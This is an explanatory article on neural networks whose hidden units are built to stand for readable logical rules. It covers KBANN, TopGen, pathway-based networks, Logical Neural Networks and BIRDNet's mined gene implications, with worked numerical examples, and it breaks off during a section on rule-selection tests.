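# Neural networks whose hidden units are readable logical rules: how they are built, read and tested, and what they cost in accuracy

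## What it means for a hidden unit to be a readable rule

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the units to reduce its errors. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and in most networks nobody can say what a single hidden unit stands for. Some researchers build networks in which each hidden unit is a *rule unit*, meaning that it stands for a logical rule over named inputs, such as "if gene A is highly active, then gene B is highly active". This approach is most appealing for tables of measurements in medicine, biology and industry, where every column already has a name and a specialist can check a rule against existing knowledge.

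What "stands for" amounts to here is less obvious than it looks, and the difficulty starts with what a hidden unit computes.

### Hidden units and distributed representation

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues (2021), in *NEWRON*, write this as

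y = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the activation function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Take a unit with two inputs, weights 0.5 and 0.8, and bias 0.1. For the inputs 2 and −1 the total is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the unit outputs 0.3. For the inputs 2 and −2 the total is −0.5, and the unit outputs 0.

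A patient reader can still describe in words what a unit with two inputs does. In a dense network, every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the layer before, so a table with 2,000 columns gives each unit of the first hidden layer 2,000 weights. Ordinary training seldom leaves any of them at exactly zero, and the next layer takes weighted sums of those units' outputs. Siciliano and colleagues illustrate the problem with MONK-2, a small artificial dataset in which each example has six attributes with whole-number values from 1 to 4. An example belongs to the class when exactly two of its attributes equal 1. Although this rule is short, they say nobody could recover it by reading the weights of a dense network.

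Besides the number of weights, distributed representation can make hidden units hard to read. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, which uses one unit for each thing. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each thing, and every unit takes part in the patterns of many things. The paper argues that this can be more efficient. Suppose that units mark the position of a point in a space, and that each unit switches on when the point is inside its own round zone. Wide, overlapping zones make each unit less specific, but the combination of active units locates the point more precisely, because a moving point crosses more zone borders. With n units and zones of radius r in k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies accuracy by 32.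 The gain disappears when many points are in the space at once, so it depends on the things represented being sparse.

Later research calls a unit that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such mixing can arise even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two units that each hold one feature and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. One unit then holds about 0.71 times the first feature minus 0.71 times the second, and the other holds the sum of the same two terms. Both units now respond to both features, but no information is lost. For example, adding the two outputs and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the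 first feature. A later layer can do this arithmetic with its weights, provided that no ReLU has cut off the negative values in between, so the task itself need not push training towards the arrangement that a human could read.

When a network represents more features than it has units, some units must represent more than one feature. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, a single unit stores the difference between two true-or-false features. A positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. This fails only when both features are present, because their difference is then also zero. If each feature is independently present in 5% of cases, both are present in one case in 400. Such a unit works well for the network but has no single meaning.

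Some units in a dense network can still be readable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes most neurons in modern language models as polysemantic but notes that neurons with a single meaning can sit in the same layer. Ordinary training does not guarantee that there will be any such neurons, or which units they will be. A rule unit is a deliberate attempt to bring back the local representation.

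### How a threshold unit computes a rule

A unit's arithmetic can carry out logic exactly. If the activation function is a step, the unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit has two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, both inputs must be true for the unit to output 1, so it computes "a AND b". (A threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5 and a step at zero.) With a threshold of 0.5, one true input is enough, so the same unit computes "a OR b". *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) notes that McCulloch and Pitts, who invented the artificial neuron, justified it in 1943 by its ability to model networks of this kind.

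Rules are made of *literals*, which are named conditions or their negations, such as "fever" or "NOT fever". A negated literal requires a negative weight. For example, a unit with weight −1 on a, weight 1 on b and a threshold of −0.5 computes "(NOT a) OR b", which is the same as the implication "if a, then b". The table lists all four cases.

| a | b | a + b | a AND b (threshold 1.5) | a OR b (threshold 0.5) | −a + b | if a, then b (threshold −0.5) |
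|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows implication, which is false only when a is true and b is false. An implication therefore counts as true whenever a is false. For example, "If the patient has a fever, then the patient has a cough" is true of every patient without a fever.

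A single threshold unit cannot compute "a or b, but not both". Each input's weight alone would have to reach the threshold, which must be above zero because the unit must output 0 when both inputs are false. The two weights together would then exceed the threshold, so the unit would also switch on when both inputs are true. Two layers can compute it, with one unit for "a AND NOT b" and one for "b AND NOT a" in the first layer, and an OR unit in the second. A set of AND rules joined by OR is called *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF, and any one of its AND rules is enough for the conclusion. Perreault and colleagues use the example "green ball or blue stick", in which the first layer combines colour with shape and the second joins the combinations.

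Every true-or-false function has a DNF, because one can always list the cases in which it is true, but the list can be long. The MONK-2 rule, which is true when exactly two of six attributes equal 1, takes 15 AND rules with six literals each, one for every pair of attributes. Counting is much more compact, and Siciliano and colleagues show a network that does this. The network first turns each attribute into a 1 if its value is below 1.1, which for whole numbers from 1 upwards means "equals 1", and then adds up the ones. One unit switches on if the count is above 1.9, another switches on if it is below 2.1, and the output unit switches on only if both do. A reader can interpret these thresholds directly, unlike the weights of a dense network. A rule that asks for at least M true conditions out of N is an *M-of-N rule*, and a threshold unit with equal weights computes one directly.

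The first step in that network is *binarisation*, which turns a number into true or false. With a threshold of 38.0 °C for body temperature, 38.1 and 41.0 would both count as "fever", but 37.9 would not, although it is only 0.2 °C below 38.1. Rules over numerical data need such thresholds, and each one discards information that a dense network could have used.

Steps are also hard to train because the usual method, gradient descent, follows the slope of the error, and a step is flat everywhere except at its jump. Siciliano and colleagues therefore also use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve with adjustable steepness. When the input is 0.5 above the threshold, a sigmoid of steepness 1 outputs about 0.62, and one of steepness 20 outputs more than 0.9999. The steep sigmoid is in practice a true-or-false condition, but the shallow one is closer to a sliding scale, so the rule "x is above the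 threshold" only approximates what the unit does.

### Three claims about the same unit

Somebody who points at a hidden unit and calls it a rule may be claiming any of three things.

- The *wiring claim*: the unit receives only the inputs that the rule names.
- The *computation claim*: the unit's output equals the truth value of the rule, in every case or at least in nearly all.
- The *explanation claim*: the unit's contribution to the output explains why the network made its prediction.

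The wiring claim is the easiest to guarantee. The designer fixes a mask, a table of zeros and ones that sets which connections exist, and it keeps all other connections at zero throughout training. Anyone can verify the claim by reading the mask. A deeper unit's named inputs are earlier rule units, so the claim is informative only to the extent that those units have clear meanings.

A mask does not determine the size or sign of the weights that remain. Consider a ReLU unit named "if a, then b" that receives only a and b and has bias 0. If both weights are 1, its outputs for the four rows of the truth table are 0, 1, 1 and 2, while the truth values of the rule are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If training moves the weights to 1 and −1 under the same mask, the outputs become 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the unit switches on exactly when the rule is broken. In *BIRDNet* (Dash, 2026), a rule unit similarly takes a weighted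 sum of two named features, rescales it and applies a ReLU, so nothing in the design forces its output to be the truth value of the implication it is named after.

Implications taken from data give a further reason to doubt that a unit computes the rule it is named after. Dash accepts an implication only if at most 5% of the samples violate it. The implication is therefore true for at least 95% of the samples, and a unit that computed it would have an almost constant output. Such a unit would do little to distinguish classes unless the few exceptions were concentrated in one class. If a unit named after such an implication does help, it is probably computing something else, such as whether both features are high.

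A unit can compute its rule correctly and still not explain the prediction. Suppose the last layer gives a weight of 2 to the unit for "a AND b" and a weight of −2 to another unit that reports a. When a and b are both true, the two contributions cancel, and the prediction depends on the other units. The rule is true and the unit computes it perfectly, but citing it as the reason for the prediction would be misleading. Perreault and colleagues show something similar on tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell from the final board whether × has won. The right answer is a DNF with eight AND rules, one for each line of three squares. Their own network, made entirely of AND and OR units, recovers these rules exactly. An earlier design, the Rule-based Representation Learner, also has AND and OR units in its hidden layer but feeds them into an ordinary weighted sum. After training, each of its units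 was a logical rule, but it represented what counts as a win only in the pattern across those units. Perreault and colleagues were comparing this design with their own, on a small task without noise, so their example shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

Hinton and colleagues warned about this situation in 1986. People who specify a network's connections by hand can easily believe they understand its behaviour, but that understanding "can often be illusory" if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

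The computation claim can also appear to hold on the available data when the wiring claim is false. For example, a unit that receives body temperature in Fahrenheit can agree with a rule about temperature in Celsius on every patient. This mismatch is harmless because the conversion is exact. But if the unit receives the activity of one gene and the rule names another that merely tends to be active at the same time, the agreement may fail on the next dataset.

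Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions for features in ordinary trained networks. They grade claims on six levels, from a statistical trace of the feature in the hidden values up to an account that correctly predicts what the network will do under new conditions, and they warn that a result at one level does not carry over to the others. Finding a feature's direction, for example, does not establish how the network uses it. The explanation claim sits near the top of such a scale, so reading the mask cannot support it, and it has to be tested with an intervention, such as switching the unit off and measuring the change in the output.

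### The alternative, the sources of rules and the price

A more common approach than building rule units is to leave the network dense and explain it afterwards. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. LIME and SHAP, for example, score the input features by their influence on a prediction. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the network and read in its place. *Fidelity* is how often the explanation or surrogate gives the same output as the model it describes. A tree that agrees with the network on 940 of 1,000 cases has a fidelity of 94%, whether or not the network was right.

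*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives weak fidelity as a main reason for building the explanation into the network instead, and lists rule-based networks among five families that do so. The argument is strong when the rule units meet the computation and explanation claims. If only a unit's wiring supports reading it as a rule, the rule written beside it may not match what the network does, and its fidelity needs to be measured like that of any other explanation.

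The rules can come from three sources. Experts can write them before training, as for KBANN, a 1990s design that turns a set of rules into an initial network. A statistical procedure can mine them from the data, as in BIRDNet. Or the network can learn them during training, as the networks of Perreault and colleagues do, by adjusting weights that express how probable it is that a condition belongs to a rule. The source matters for the three claims because rules from experts or mining exist before the network does, so training can make a unit depart from its rule. A rule learned during training has no earlier version to depart from, but converting its continuous weights to true-or-false conditions can change it.

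All three routes restrict what the network can compute, or at least what it can easily learn, which may reduce its accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether it must. Siciliano and colleagues report that their networks match or outperform standard ones on several tabular datasets, although only the step-function version of their units translates directly into exact rules. Dash reports a trade-off between symbolic interpretability and predictive performance on biomedical data. A drop in accuracy could come from having few connections, from binarisation, or from the choice of built-in rules, and comparing the network only with a dense one cannot show which is responsible.

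## Wiring a network from rules that experts supply

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) turns a specialist's rules into a network that gives the same answers, then revises the rules by training the network on classified examples. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) claim the idea of training such a network as their contribution, but not its construction.

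KBANN accepts if-then rules without variables. Each rule has one conclusion and one or more conditions, called antecedents, which must all hold. To express an OR, the expert writes several rules with the same conclusion. One rule's conclusion can be an antecedent of another rule, as long as no chain of rules forms a loop. These intermediate conclusions become the hidden units, so a rule set that goes straight from inputs to final answer produces a network with no hidden units.

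### From rules to weights

A KBANN unit passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum − bias)).

This formula subtracts the bias from the weighted sum, so the output is above 0.5 when the sum exceeds the bias. For an AND rule, KBANN gives each plain antecedent a weight of ω and each negated one a weight of −ω. It sets the bias to (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain antecedents. The sum reaches Pω only when every plain antecedent is true and every negated one is false. One false plain antecedent or one true negated antecedent lowers the sum to (P − 1)ω, so the bias lies midway between these two values. For an OR rule, every weight is ω and the bias is ω/2, so one true antecedent is enough to exceed it. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, a value they found by experiment.

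An OR of several AND rules needs extra units. Suppose a conclusion follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven feed one unit with equal weights, any threshold low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate the unit also lets 1, 3 and 4 activate it, although they satisfy neither rule. KBANN therefore gives each AND rule its own unit and feeds these units into another that computes the OR.

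Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the translation with four rules about membership of a category A. A holds if B and C hold. B holds if H is false, and also if G is true and F is false. C holds if I and J are true. The letters F to J are inputs, and two extra units, X and Y, handle the two ways of proving B. X is necessary although its rule has only one antecedent, because an OR unit needs a positive signal to switch on and a false H sends none. With ω = 4, the formulas give these settings:

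| Unit | Rule | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | NOT H | H: −4 | −2 |
| Y | G AND NOT F | G: 4, F: −4 | 2 |
| B | X OR Y | X: 4, Y: 4 | 2 |
| C | I AND J | I: 4, J: 4 | 6 |
| A | B AND C | B: 4, C: 4 | 6 |

When F is false and the other four inputs are true, X receives −4, which is 2 below its bias, and outputs 0.12. Y receives 4, which is 2 above its bias, and outputs 0.88. B then receives 4 × (0.12 + 0.88) = 4 and outputs 0.88, as does C. A receives about 7.05 and outputs 0.74. The rules also prove A in this case, through "G AND NOT F". If F is also true, Y falls to 0.12, B to 0.26 and A to 0.19, and the rules no longer prove A. Over all 32 combinations of the five inputs, A's output is at least 0.69 when the rules prove A and below 0.20 when they do not, so a cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the rules exactly.

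This agreement depends on ω being large enough for the rule set. A true hidden unit in the example often outputs 0.88 instead of 1, and these shortfalls add up. An AND unit with five hidden antecedents, each at 0.88, would receive 17.6 against a bias of 18, so its output would stay below 0.5 even though all five are true. Doubling ω to 8 solves this, because the five units then each output 0.98. But larger weights also make the sigmoids more like step functions, and so harder to train.

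### Making room for training

So far the network contains only the inputs and links that the rules mention, and the rules may be wrong or incomplete. To extend the network, KBANN first numbers the units by level, which is the length of the longest path back to an input. It adds hidden units at particular levels if the user asks, and adds inputs that are missing from the rules but that a specialist considers relevant. It then connects every unit in one level to every unit in the next with links of weight zero. Finally, it shifts all weights by small random amounts so that units with identical settings can develop differently.

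Before training, every unit in the small example computes its rule. However, unit Y also has faint links from H, I and J, so a reader cannot conclude from the diagram of the rules that Y depends only on the units in its rule. Training can strengthen these links, and KBANN has no mask to prevent this. Training can also change the weights that came from the rules, although Towell and Shavlik froze some units in one of their networks because those units held definitions.

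The outputs of a network built from rules also start near 0 or 1, whether or not they are right. Under the usual squared error, gradient descent hardly changes a sigmoid unit in that state. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy error instead, which produces a strong correction when such an output is wrong. They also tried a penalty for departing from the rules. If a weight has moved a distance d from its starting value, the penalty is proportional to d²/(1 + d²). This fraction is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and never reaches 1, so the penalty discourages small changes in every weight but lets a few weights move far. It mainly made trained networks easier to interpret, but none of the experiments in the 1994 paper used it.

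Whether the names still fit the units after training has to be tested. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that the units' meanings were usually quite stable, but cited Sutton's 1986 doubt that this holds in general.

### What the initial rules were worth

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems about DNA, treated as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches before genes where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds. The data had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. According to the rules, a promoter needs contact with the enzyme and a suitable conformation. Contact requires one of four patterns about 35 letters before the gene's start, such as TTGACA beginning at position −36, and one of four other patterns about 10 letters before the start.

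These rules required so many matching letters that they accepted none of the 106 sequences as promoters. They still classified 50% correctly, because half of the sequences were not promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the borders of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. About a quarter of the 3,190 examples were borders where such a stretch begins, a quarter were borders where one ends, and half were neither. The rules classified 61% correctly, but they recognised only 3% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so they must have classified nearly all the "neither" examples correctly. Answering "neither" every time would have scored about 50%.

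Even these poor rules made a good starting point. After training on 80 promoter examples, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5% on new ones. With small training sets, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than a dense network's on both problems. With the largest sets, it was about 4 points lower on promoters but 2 points higher on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution when there was enough data.

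Towell and Shavlik ran two further experiments to separate the effect of the connections from that of the starting weights. In the first, they kept the structure of the promoter network but replaced the weights and biases from the rules with random values near zero. These networks made more errors than KBANN and did no better than dense ones. In the second, they took a network with one ordinary hidden layer, connected it only to the inputs that the rules mention, and restored the missing links in steps of 5%. The best version, with 15% of the missing links restored, beat the dense network but was still significantly worse than KBANN. On this dataset, at least, the benefit came from having the links and the weights together.

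### Missing rules and TopGen

Towell and Shavlik also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Superfluous rules did little harm, because a random rule with four antecedents matches only about one sequence in 256. Missing rules did more harm, and KBANN lost its advantage over a dense network once more than about 10% of the rules were gone.

The small rule set above shows why. Suppose the specialist forgot that B also holds when G is true and F is false. The network then has no unit Y, but the training data still include examples that belong to A because of the forgotten rule. Training can fit these examples only by changing units that stand for something else. For instance, it might strengthen the weak link from G to X until X switches on even when H is true. X would then no longer mean "NOT H", although that rule was correct. Opitz and Shavlik confirm in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based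 Neural Networks* that training can corrupt correct rules when others are missing, and that such networks generalise poorly.

One remedy is to add units by hand. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did this for splice junctions, where the rules lacked some necessary intermediate terms. Each new unit received 20 consecutive letters of DNA and fed only one output, so that it served a single purpose. The additions lowered the error rate. Since no rule provided names for the new units, Towell and colleagues labelled them by the stretch of DNA they covered until they could find better names by reading the trained weights.

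TopGen, which Opitz and Shavlik built on KBANN, uses search to decide where to add units. It favours places where reversing a unit's output would correct many errors. *Data-Driven Theory Refinement Algorithms* describes the search as a queue of candidate networks, ranked by their accuracy on examples held back from training. TopGen takes the best network, makes several versions with units added in different places, trains them and puts them in the queue. These additions correspond to edits of a rule set. Adding an input to an OR unit is like adding a rule, so more cases satisfy it, while adding an input to an AND unit is like adding a condition, so fewer do. Opitz and Shavlik (1997) report that TopGen classified new examples significantly better than KBANN in several domains. A new unit's position shows how it affects the conclusion above it, but somebody still has to work out from its weights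 what it detects.

### Units named after pathways

Writing rules by hand limits the size of a network, so biologists have turned to curated databases that record thousands of relations between genes and the processes they take part in. DCell (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018, *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*) predicts how fast a yeast cell grows when certain genes are missing. Its structure follows the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that arranges cell components and processes from the specific to the general. Each of the 2,526 terms in the network receives input only from the genes and narrower terms listed under it in the catalogue.

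P-NET applies the same idea to prostate cancer, using Reactome, a database of biological pathways. A pathway is a set of molecules and reactions that together carry out a process such as cell death. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) describes the network as having 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. Each gene unit receives three inputs, for mutation, extra copies and deletion of that gene. The gene units feed the units for the pathways that contain those genes, and the pathway units feed the units for broader pathways. P-NET's developers trained it on the genomes of 1,013 patients to distinguish primary from metastatic cancer.

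Anyone can check whether a unit computes "G AND NOT F", because that rule has a truth value for every example. A pathway name such as "cell death" is a concept, not a rule. It doesn't specify which combination of gene defects should switch a unit on, or even whether a high output should mean that the process is active or broken. Gene names have the same problem. Three true-or-false inputs allow 256 truth tables, and a single threshold unit can compute 104 of them, including "mutated OR deleted" and "mutated AND NOT deleted", all of which fit the gene's name. The wiring claim can therefore hold perfectly for a unit labelled only with a name, even though the computation claim has no content to test.

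In DCell, Ma and colleagues represent each named term with a group of 20 to 1,075 units rather than a single unit, using larger groups for terms that cover more genes. The name applies to the group as a whole, and the representation within it can be as distributed as in any dense layer.

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) describes networks in which every unit represents a gene or protein and every link represents a documented regulatory relation. In a cell, signals pass from receptors through signalling proteins to the proteins that switch genes on and off. The network runs in the opposite direction because it infers the receptor's state from measured gene activity. A unit named after a regulating protein therefore estimates that protein's activity from the genes it controls. The databases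 that supply the links include relations observed in any biological setting, so a link does not show that the relation operates in the cells under study.

The units in these networks cannot be read as rules, so users rank them by importance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the prediction. A high score for a pathway can suggest where to look next, but users cannot tell from it what about the pathway matters. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that retraining P-NET from different random starting weights changed some of the rankings.

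### Formulas that constrain the unit itself

Logical Neural Networks take the opposite course and protect the meaning of each unit during training. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, give every fact and every AND, OR, NOT or implication in a set of formulas its own neuron. In the formula "if fever and cough, then flu", one neuron stands for the AND and another for the implication. A truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, and for inputs x₁ to xₙ an AND neuron computes

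β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₙ(1 − xₙ),

cut off at 0 and 1. Each input thus lowers the result in proportion to how far it falls short of true.

The weights may change, but only within limits that keep the neuron an AND. The user chooses a threshold α above one half. Values of at least α count as true, and values of at most 1 − α count as false. Two conditions must then hold:

β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ α, and β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every input i.

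The first condition guarantees a true output when all inputs are true, and the second guarantees a false output when any input is false. Suppose α is 0.8 and there are two inputs. With β and both weights at 1, two inputs of 0.8 give 0.6, which is neither true nor false and so breaks the first condition. With both weights at 1.5 and β at 1.4, the same inputs give 0.8, which is true. If one input is 0.2 and the other is 1, the output is 0.2, which is false. Riegel and colleagues' method can relax the second condition so that training can drop an input, which amounts to removing part of the formula.

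Each neuron has a lower and an upper bound on its truth value instead of a single number. If nothing is known about a fact, its bounds are 0 and 1. The network tightens the bounds by passing information from the parts of a formula to the whole and back. With all weights and β at 1, the truth value of "if x, then y" is 1 − x + y, capped at 1. So if the implication is at least 0.95 true and x is at least 0.9 true, y must be at least 0.85 true. When data and formulas conflict, a lower bound can end up above its upper bound, and training is meant to reduce such contradictions. In KBANN, by contrast, a conflict between rule and data appears only as a change in the weights.

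Compositional Relational Machines use rules about objects and their parts, not just rules about a table's columns. In *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022), Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues start with simple features written in relations that a specialist supplies. For a molecule, two such features might be "it has a ring that is aromatic" and "it has a ring that contains nitrogen". Each later unit builds on one or two earlier units. One operation joins two features with AND, which here gives a molecule with an aromatic ring and a ring that contains nitrogen. The other takes a single feature and requires two of its objects to be the same, so that one ring must be aromatic and contain nitrogen. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these two operations can produce all the more complex features in the chosen language.

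The limit on predecessors lets a reader trace any unit's definition back in small steps. The definitions can still be long, since a unit d layers of AND above the inputs may combine 2ᵈ simple features. Each unit's logical feature is exact because the construction defines it, but the unit also has a continuous activation function and learned weights. The number that reaches the output depends on those weights too, so a correct label does not establish that the feature explains the output.

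### What each design fixes

| Design | Connections | Weights | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | rules set the strong links, but training can strengthen added ones | rules set the starting values, which training can change | ordinary sigmoid |
| TopGen | as in KBANN, with new units added by search | as in KBANN, with new weights to learn | ordinary sigmoid |
| DCell and P-NET | the database fixes them | training sets them freely | ordinary smooth function |
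| Logical Neural Networks | the formulas fix them | training sets them within logical limits | depends on the connective |
| Compositional Relational Machines | at most two predecessors per unit | training sets them | continuous function, beside a separate logical feature |

Only Logical Neural Networks restrict both the weights and the activation function, which ties a neuron's output to its formula after training. This also makes them the most dependent on the expert. A P-NET unit can learn whichever combination of defects predicts metastasis, and a KBANN unit can move towards a better rule than its initial one. But an AND neuron under Riegel and colleagues' conditions stays an AND even where an OR would fit the data better, and correcting it requires rewriting the formula.

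## Wiring a network from rules mined in the data

BIRDNet gets its rules from the training data, so it needs neither an expert nor a curated database. It searches for Boolean implications, which are rules of the form "if a is high (or low), then b is high (or low)" that hold with few exceptions, and gives each one its own hidden unit. These implications only relate one feature to another, whereas KBANN's rules lead step by step to the class that the network should predict. Training therefore still has to determine which implications matter for the prediction.

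### Implications as a tool for biologists

The idea comes from genomics. Sahoo, Dill and colleagues (2008), in *Boolean implication networks derived from large scale, whole genome microarray datasets*, searched 4,787 human samples for implications between the activity levels of genes. For example, XIST is normally active only in female tissue and RPS4Y1 lies on the Y chromosome, so if XIST is high, RPS4Y1 is low. Similarly, a high GABRA6 implies a high GABRB1, because GABRA6 is active mainly in the cerebellum and GABRB1 is specific to the central nervous system, which includes the cerebellum. The converse does not hold, because other parts of the brain have a high GABRB1 without a high GABRA6.

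About 99% of the 208 million relationships in the human data were one-way in this sense. Correlation, the more usual measure of how two genes are related, misses most of them. In one group of genes that Sahoo and colleagues examined, 98.8% of the one-way implications had a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65, while correlation-based networks often require at least 0.7. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that an implication does not show that one gene influences the other and may fail in other tissues or conditions.

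Biologists have used such implications to decide what to study next. *The Power of Boolean Implication Networks* (Sahoo, 2012) gives an example from bladder cancer, where the protein keratin 5 marks immature cells and keratin 20 marks cells that have developed further. To find a marker of even less mature cells, researchers looked for genes whose high level implies both high keratin 5 and low keratin 20. This led them to keratin 14, which then predicted patients' outcomes in separate data. The researchers chose a few implications for a stated reason and checked the result against other evidence, whereas BIRDNet turns thousands of implications into connections before anyone has looked at them.

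### From measurements to high and low

BIRDNet classifies each measurement as high or low using a threshold for that feature, which it finds with a procedure called StepMiner. StepMiner, as described in *Identification of thresholds for dichotomizing DNA methylation data*, sorts the feature's values, tries every way of cutting the sorted list in two, and replaces the values in each part with their mean. It keeps the cut at which the two means fit the data best and puts the threshold halfway between the values on either side of that cut.

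For the values 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, a cut after the first value leaves a total squared error of 37, and cuts after the second, third and fourth leave 21.2, 2.5 and 29. The third cut leaves the smallest error, so the threshold is 6.5, midway between 4 and 9.

StepMiner returns a threshold even when the data contain no step. For the whole numbers from 1 to 10 it picks 5.5, so 5 counts as low and 6 as high, although the gap between them is no larger than any other. Sahoo and colleagues therefore ignored every sample within 0.5 of the threshold on a logarithmic scale, and dropped genes with more than two thirds of their values in that zone. They found that without this margin, noise near the thresholds would have hidden many pairs of genes that rise and fall together. Dash uses no margin, so any value above the threshold counts as high.

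BIRDNet uses the thresholds only to find implications. The network receives the original measurements, rescaled to a common mean and spread, so binarisation determines which features share a unit but does not discard information from the inputs. The threshold in a rule such as "if a is high, then b is high" therefore does not appear in the network.

### Testing an implication

Two features, each high or low, can occur in four combinations, and each implication forbids one of them.

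| Implication | Forbidden combination |
|---|---|
| if a is high, then b is high | a high, b low |
| if a is low, then b is low | a low, b high |
| if a is high, then b is low | a high, b high |
| if a is low, then b is high | a low, b low |

If the first two implications both hold, BIRDNet merges them into "a and b are equivalent". If the last two both hold, it merges them into "a and b are opposite", which makes six types in all. Every implication can also be written a second way. For example, "if b is low, then a is low" is the same rule as "if a is high, then b is high", because both forbid a being high while b is low.

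An implication must pass two tests. First, exceptions may make up at most 5% of all samples. Second, they must be much rarer than they would be if the two features were unrelated. If a is high in a share P(a high) of the samples and b is low in a share P(b low), unrelated features would produce the forbidden combination in a share

q = P(a high) × P(b low).

BIRDNet computes the probability p that n samples would contain no more exceptions than were observed if each sample were an exception with probability q. It accepts the implication only if p is below 10⁻⁶. With no exceptions, p is (1 − q)ⁿ.

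Suppose that a is high in 5% of samples and b is low in 50%, so q is 0.025. One of Dash's datasets, on colon cancer, has 566 samples. If a and b were unrelated, we would expect about 14 exceptions. The probability of none would be 0.975⁵⁶⁶, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so an implication with no exceptions passes. But Dash mines implications only from the training data, which in five-fold cross-validation is four fifths of the samples. With 453 training samples, the probability of no exceptions rises to about 10⁻⁵, and the implication fails. It needs at least 546 samples to pass. Each fold can therefore produce different rules, and so a differently wired network.

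The test is stricter than necessary here. About 23 of the 453 samples have a high a. If b were unrelated to a, each of these would have an even chance of a low b, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 8 million, well below 10⁻⁶. BIRDNet's p is larger because its formula also treats the number of samples with a high a as variable. This makes it harder to find rules for features that are seldom high, which may include the markers of a rare class.

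For evenly divided features, the 5% limit is the stricter test. If a is high in half of 453 samples and b is low in half, unrelated features would produce about 113 exceptions. Even 70 exceptions would give a p below 10⁻⁶, but the limit allows only 22.

#### How many rules arise by chance

A table with 2,000 features has 1,999,000 pairs of features and four possible rules for each pair, or about 8 million rules to test. If all the features were unrelated, at most about eight rules would pass a cut-off of 10⁻⁶. That is negligible beside the 5,000 rules that BIRDNet may keep in a layer, and the 5% limit reduces the number further.

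The colon cancer data have 54,675 features. Testing every pair would take about 6 billion tests and could produce up to 6,000 rules by chance. Dash first selects 2,000 features with an F-test, which ranks features by how much they differ between classes relative to how much they vary within each class. The search for implications doesn't use the class labels, but on the datasets with the most features it covers only those selected using the labels.

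A rule that passes is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but this is a modest result in data that mix several tissues or cancer types, because genes active in the same tissue are related for that reason alone. Passing is also little evidence that an implication is strong or useful.

#### Two other ways to choose rules

Sahoo and colleagues used a different pair of tests. The first subtracts the observed number of exceptions from the expected number and divides by the square root of the expected number, and the result must exceed 3. The second is an error rate, which must stay below 0.1. It averages the share of samples with a high a that are exceptions and the share of samples with a low b that are exceptions. To estimate how many implications arose by chance, they shuffled each gene's values independently and repeated the search 20 times. In the human data, the shuffled versions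 produced about one implication for every 10,000 in the real data.

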